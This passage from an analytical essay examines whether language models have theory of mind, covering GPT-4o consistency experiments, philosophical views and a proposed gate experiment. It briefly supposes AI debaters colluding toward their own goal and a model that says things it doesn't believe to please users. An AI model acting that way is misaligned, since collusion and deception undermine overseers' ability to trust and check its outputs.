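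How members combine their choices matters too. In one simulation, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The citizens' preferences were then changed, and a model that treated each country as one agent was used to predict the results. The baseline predicted no change. When each country adopted the median vote, the one-agent model's error was 88.6% smaller than the baseline's. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone, its error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's. The citizens' preferences came from the same source in both cases, so the difference came from the voting rule.

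Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to language agents but report no experiments with them. One use would be in debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The method could fail if the debaters worked together towards a goal of their own, even if neither thought of the other as a partner.

Riedl's game allows a rough version of the test. A single agent that controlled all ten numbers could run a binary search on their sum. There are 501 possible sums, so it would always find the target within nine rounds. Only about 23% of Riedl's groups finished before round ten. So most groups did not behave like one competent agent searching for the target, although a model of a less capable agent might still describe them well.

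## Does good social reasoning show a real model of other minds?

Riedl's ten agents may have settled into different roles without any idea of what the others were thinking. A single model might likewise answer questions about Sally correctly without any idea of what she thinks. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes theory of mind as a core part of how people socialise and talk, and says it is reasonable to expect it in any agent that socialises at a human level. But an agent might socialise that well without theory of mind, and researchers disagree about whether that would matter.

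### Four views of what counts

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, take the word "theory" literally. On their view, someone with a theory of mind has a causal model, a single set of principles about how beliefs, desires and costs produce actions, and uses it both to predict what people will do and to explain what they have done. The principles may differ from ours, since children, apes and people in different cultures may each have their own version.

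A less strict view, close to that of Riemer and colleagues, is that an agent has a real model of other minds if it can reliably predict others' behavior and use those predictions. An agent that did both in many kinds of situations would qualify even if it relied on a thousand unconnected rules.

Others think that language models have learned patterns in how people write and behave, and that these patterns fail in situations unlike the text they came from. Shapira and colleagues suspected that models use shallow shortcuts of this kind.

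The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defend interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. On this view, what happens inside the system is not directly relevant. We could say that a model thinks Sally expects to find the chocolate in the basket if this description predicts what the model does.

### Fruit and films

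Muchovej and colleagues tested the causal-model view with two small worlds. In the first, John stands beside a closed box, about fifty steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what John believes is in each container, what each really holds and which fruits he likes. GPT-4o has to say where he would go for a piece of fruit. Nine combinations of beliefs, nine of contents and three of tastes (he always likes at least one fruit) make 243 versions.

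In the second world, Alex is at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or an action-romance. Every version of the fruit problem has a counterpart here, with a wait instead of a walk.

The researchers recorded the probability GPT-4o assigned to each answer. They tested the May 2024 version in November 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

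Muchovej and colleagues first compared GPT-4o's predictions with those of HumanToM, a program that weighs beliefs, desires and costs, and with those of programs that leave some of these out. The table uses figures from a draft they posted and shows the percentage of versions in which GPT-4o agreed with each program.

| What the program considers | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, desires and costs (HumanToM) | 87 | 60 |
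| Desires and costs | 66 | 49 |
| Costs only | 74 | 45 |
| Beliefs and desires | 28 | 25 |

HumanToM fits best in both worlds. Its 87% agreement with GPT-4o is only slightly higher than its agreement with a program that always answered "box" would be, because HumanToM chooses the box in 85% of versions. But the percentages imply that GPT-4o chose the basket in 34 of the 36 versions where HumanToM does, and the later film in all 36 of the matching versions. In almost all their disagreements, GPT-4o sent the character to the far option and HumanToM chose the near one. This happened in 29 versions with fruit and 97 with films.

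The researchers then had GPT-4o predict a character's actions and also infer from his actions what he believed or wanted. They measured how well its answers in one world predicted its answers in the other, with a correlation of 1 meaning that the answers matched perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated.

| GPT-4o's answers about | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
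| Beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| Desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract model of other minds, though they allow that its belief inferences might resemble one.

### Are the two worlds equivalent?

This conclusion depends on the two worlds having the same logic, but they differ in at least one way. If John dislikes oranges, he can still take an apple from a box of apples and oranges. But Alex can't watch only the action in an action-romance, so if he dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait for a pure action film.

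Suppose someone reasons exactly like HumanToM in both worlds, except that they send Alex to wait in such cases. They would choose the far option in 36 versions with fruit and 54 with films, and their predictions in the two worlds would have a correlation of 0.78. A perfectly consistent reasoner could therefore have a correlation well below 1. GPT-4o's is lower still, at 0.48, so this difference can't fully explain it unless GPT-4o also treated the wait as less of a burden than the walk. Mixed films also affect inferences about desires, since choosing one suggests that Alex likes both genres, while taking fruit from a mixed box reveals little about which fruit John likes.

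The wording of the questions may also have differed. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, an earlier workshop paper by Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025), prints the prompts. They ask which container John *would* take fruit from but which screening Alex *should* go to. The film prompt also states which films are really showing, so "should" could mean what is best given those facts. The later study probably used the same question, since its consistency scores for films match those in the workshop paper. But GPT-4o can't have answered from the facts alone, because it would then have missed many of the 36 versions in which the later film is the right choice given Alex's beliefs.

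### Forwards and backwards

Perhaps GPT-4o has two narrow theories, one for fruit and one for films. The third part of the study tested this by checking whether the model's predictions were consistent with its inferences within each world.

Anyone who can predict actions from desires can also work backwards, using Bayes' rule:

P(desire | action, belief) ∝ P(action | desire, belief) × P(desire)

Suppose John believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges, and he walks to the basket. Suppose also that a model assigns this walk a probability of 0.9 if he likes only oranges, 0.1 if he likes only apples, and 0.1 if he likes both. If all three preferences are equally likely beforehand, the probability that he likes only oranges is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82.

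The researchers worked backwards in this way from GPT-4o's own predictions and compared the results with its answers to direct questions. They found no positive correlation with fruit. With films, according to the workshop paper, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together.

This test is strict because the answer depends on what one assumes about John's tastes before seeing him move. Most people like both apples and oranges. If the chance that John likes both is 0.8 and the other two tastes have 0.1 each, the probability that he likes only oranges drops from 0.82 to 0.5. GPT-4o's answer could reflect a reasonable assumption that the researchers did not make.

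They therefore added a more generous test. GPT-4o infers a belief or desire from an action, the researchers put this inference into the original prompt, and GPT-4o passes if it now predicts the same action. These are the percentages it passed:

| GPT-4o infers | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 77.6 | 81.1 |
| Desires | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| Both | 55.6 | 88.9 |

The last row covers only 18 cases per world. GPT-4o passed 10 in the fruit world and 16 in the film world, and an answer that ignored what the character did would pass 9. So GPT-4o's inferences about fruit are hardly better than that, while its inferences about films fit its predictions quite well.

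The workshop paper called the film scores "striking agreement", but the 2026 paper counts the same scores as a failure because a real causal model should reach almost 100%. Both papers conclude that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated, which seems too strong for films. A revision in February 2026 left the results unchanged. A 2025 conference abstract by Muchovej and colleagues limits this conclusion to GPT-4o, whereas the abstract of the 2026 paper extends it to language models in general. The 2026 paper acknowledges testing only one model but predicts similar results for others, because earlier research found that language models struggle to recover causal models from statistical regularities.

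### Would people pass?

One could reply that people are inconsistent too. Someone may explain a friend's behaviour in a way that conflicts with how they predict it the next day, and we don't conclude that they lack a theory of mind.

The study reports no human control. HumanToM is a program based on earlier research into how people judge actions, so its perfect consistency is not evidence that people are consistent. The researchers chose not to use human answers as the standard, since a model might have a theory of mind unlike ours. But testing people could still show that a mind with a theory of mind can pass the test. If people's own predictions in the two worlds had a correlation of 0.5, we would have to conclude that either the test is flawed or people lack theory of mind too.

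The reply is only partly convincing, because people's careless slips should affect all kinds of answers about equally, but GPT-4o's correlations range from 0.18 for desires to 0.78 for beliefs. Random word sampling doesn't explain these results either, because the researchers read the probabilities directly.

### The argument from behaviour reading

Even perfect consistency might not satisfy a determined sceptic. In 2007, the psychologists Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli argued that experiments with animals had not shown that any of them attribute mental states. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

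1. Nobody can observe a mental state. If a chimpanzee works out that a rival has seen some food, it must do so from things it can observe, such as where the rival was facing.
2. A rule could connect those observations directly to what the rival will do, without any mention of seeing.
3. An animal with this rule would behave just like one that thinks about what its rival has seen, so its success cannot show which of the two it is.

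One such rule, given in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, is that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body faces it.

The argument that a long enough list of rules could replace theory of mind, if it works purely on logic, applies to people as well as language models. What we know about other people's beliefs also comes from what we have seen and heard. Anyone who uses the argument only against language models therefore needs a reason to exempt people. Some philosophers accept rule-based accounts of this kind for much of everyday life, and *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* discusses them.

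One possible reason to believe that people model other minds is that each of us knows from our own case that we think about other people's beliefs. That may convince me about myself, but I can apply it to you only by assuming that you are like me. People can also say that they are thinking about someone else's beliefs. Language models can say so too, but this is poor evidence because they have learned from people who say it. The most promising reason is that people cope with situations for which they could not have learned a rule, but a language model could in principle provide the same evidence.

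The argument is more useful when it covers only the rules that a particular subject could have learned. A language model learns from descriptions of millions of lives, whereas a chimpanzee can learn only from its own, so ruling out a learned rule in a language model takes a more unusual situation. This version of the argument gives more reason to doubt theory of mind in language models than in people, but still allows theory of mind to be shown.

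*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* considers a proposal by the psychologist Andrew Whiten the closest thing to a test both sides could accept. Whiten suggested looking for an intervening variable, a single internal state that many observations feed into and many predictions draw on. If five signs can show that Sally missed the move, and four predictions follow from her missing it, separate rules would require 5 × 4 = 20 connections, while a single state in the middle would require only 5 + 4 = 9.

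A language model could easily store twenty rules, so we can't conclude that it uses a state in the middle just because that would take fewer rules. Researchers can test for such a state by changing it inside the model, which should change all four predictions. The lookback experiments similarly swapped labels inside a model, but they tested only one kind of answer. Sahin and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter for false beliefs also handle outdated photographs, so a state in the middle need not be specifically about minds.

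Animal researchers have also tried situations where the animal has no ready-made rule to follow. The dog study gave dogs experience with unfamiliar barriers and tested whether they used it to work out what somebody else could see. According to the study's title, they did not. The ravens did take into account whether a competitor could see them, even when the competitor was out of sight, so they can't have been responding to its gaze.

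### Does the model believe anything itself?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions of their own. Whether models can represent other people's is a separate question, but part of the answer applies to both, because a system that represents nothing can't represent what someone else believes.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. An internal state represents something if:

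- it carries information about that thing
- it affects what the system does
- it takes part in reasoning that people would recognise
- its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents
- it exists because a process such as evolution selected it

They argue that language models meet all five, and rely heavily on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could still read from its activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers changed this activity, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. It also played well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training. As for selection, training keeps the settings that reduce a model's errors, much as evolution keeps traits that help an animal survive.

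The same model also provides evidence for the other side. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a later analysis that suggests the model uses thousands of narrow rules to choose its moves based on the board. A language model might likewise represent what Sally believes but have no general principles about how people act on their beliefs.

Beliefs and desires also require dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Coding agents seem to fit this account, since they break a goal into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. But users set their goals, and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. The philosopher Raphaël Millière also argues that training gives models only shallow tendencies that depend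 on the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore leave open whether language models have the dispositions that beliefs and desires require.

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others are more sceptical. A slight change in a question can make a language model behave very differently, so it is hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to their case and suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe.

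The second reply is risky for an interpretationist because if we can count any answer that doesn't fit as a lie, no answer could show we were wrong about what the model believes. The first reply is more plausible, but it limits what we can claim. An agent that exists for one conversation has a view of Sally only for that conversation, and a reworded prompt may produce another agent with a different view.

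Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raise a more basic objection with a story about an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages without ever seeing what they describe. Bender and Koller argue that when one islander invents a catapult and writes about it, the octopus has no idea what the message is about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a clever octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages.

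That reply seems stronger for minds than for catapults, because the islanders' beliefs and desires help produce every message the octopus intercepts. But Franke (2026) points out in *On Emergent Social World Models* that text gives less direct information about what speakers have in mind than about the language itself. People rarely write down what they take for granted about each other.

### An experiment to separate the views

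The causal-model view and the pattern view lead to different predictions about what language models can do. The other two views are partly about what should count as "theory of mind", so an experiment can show whether a model meets their standards but not whether those standards are right.

One way to test all four would be to adapt the dog experiment for language agents. An agent works with a shared set of folders and can look at them only through a gate. The two kinds of gate have invented names, such as "vel" and "tam". The agent's tools show every change to the folders through one kind and nothing new through the other. The researchers assign the names at random, so the agent has to learn which is which by using both.

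The agent then learns that Ann was behind a tam gate while somebody moved her file from the red folder to the blue one. In separate copies of the same conversation, it has to do one of four things:

1. Predict which folder Ann will open.
2. Leave a note for her in the folder she will open first.
3. Decide whether to spend a point on telling her about the move.
4. Work out, after seeing which folder another colleague opened, which kind of gate that colleague had used.

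No text in the training data describes what people do behind a tam gate, and the agent has only used the gates itself. The views lead to different expectations:

| View | What it expects or requires |
|---|---|
| General causal model | Success on all four tasks without examples, with mistakes that go together |
| Reliable prediction and use | Success on tasks 1 to 3 in many settings, whether or not the mistakes go together |
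| Patterns of text | Success when the gates are called "glass" and "brick", but near-guessing with invented names |
| Interpretationism | A description of what the agent thinks Ann knows forecasts its behaviour, even when the prompt changes, better than a list of its habits |

Mistakes are informative because an agent that answers all four tasks from one idea of what Ann saw should get them all right or all wrong. If it gets each task right 80% of the time, it should get all four right in about 80% of cases and all four wrong in about 20%. An agent with the same accuracy that uses four unrelated rules should get all four right in only about 41% of cases (0.8⁴) and all four wrong in about 0.16% (0.2⁴). Difficult cases could also make mistakes cluster, so every case should appear in several wordings.

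Researchers should give people the same tasks to see how consistent a mind with a theory of mind is. Another condition could replace Ann with a program that copies the list of folders through a gate. If an agent does equally well with the program, it may be tracking outdated information in general. With an open-weight model, researchers could change the activity that records which gate Ann used and see whether the answers to the first three tasks change together.

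A follower of Penn and Povinelli could still say that the agent has only learned a rule, such as "anyone behind a gate that hid changes from me will act as if nothing had changed". But this rule would apply to new gates, people and actions, and the agent could also use it to reason back from actions to gates. The agent would seem to gain nothing by also thinking that Ann doesn't know.
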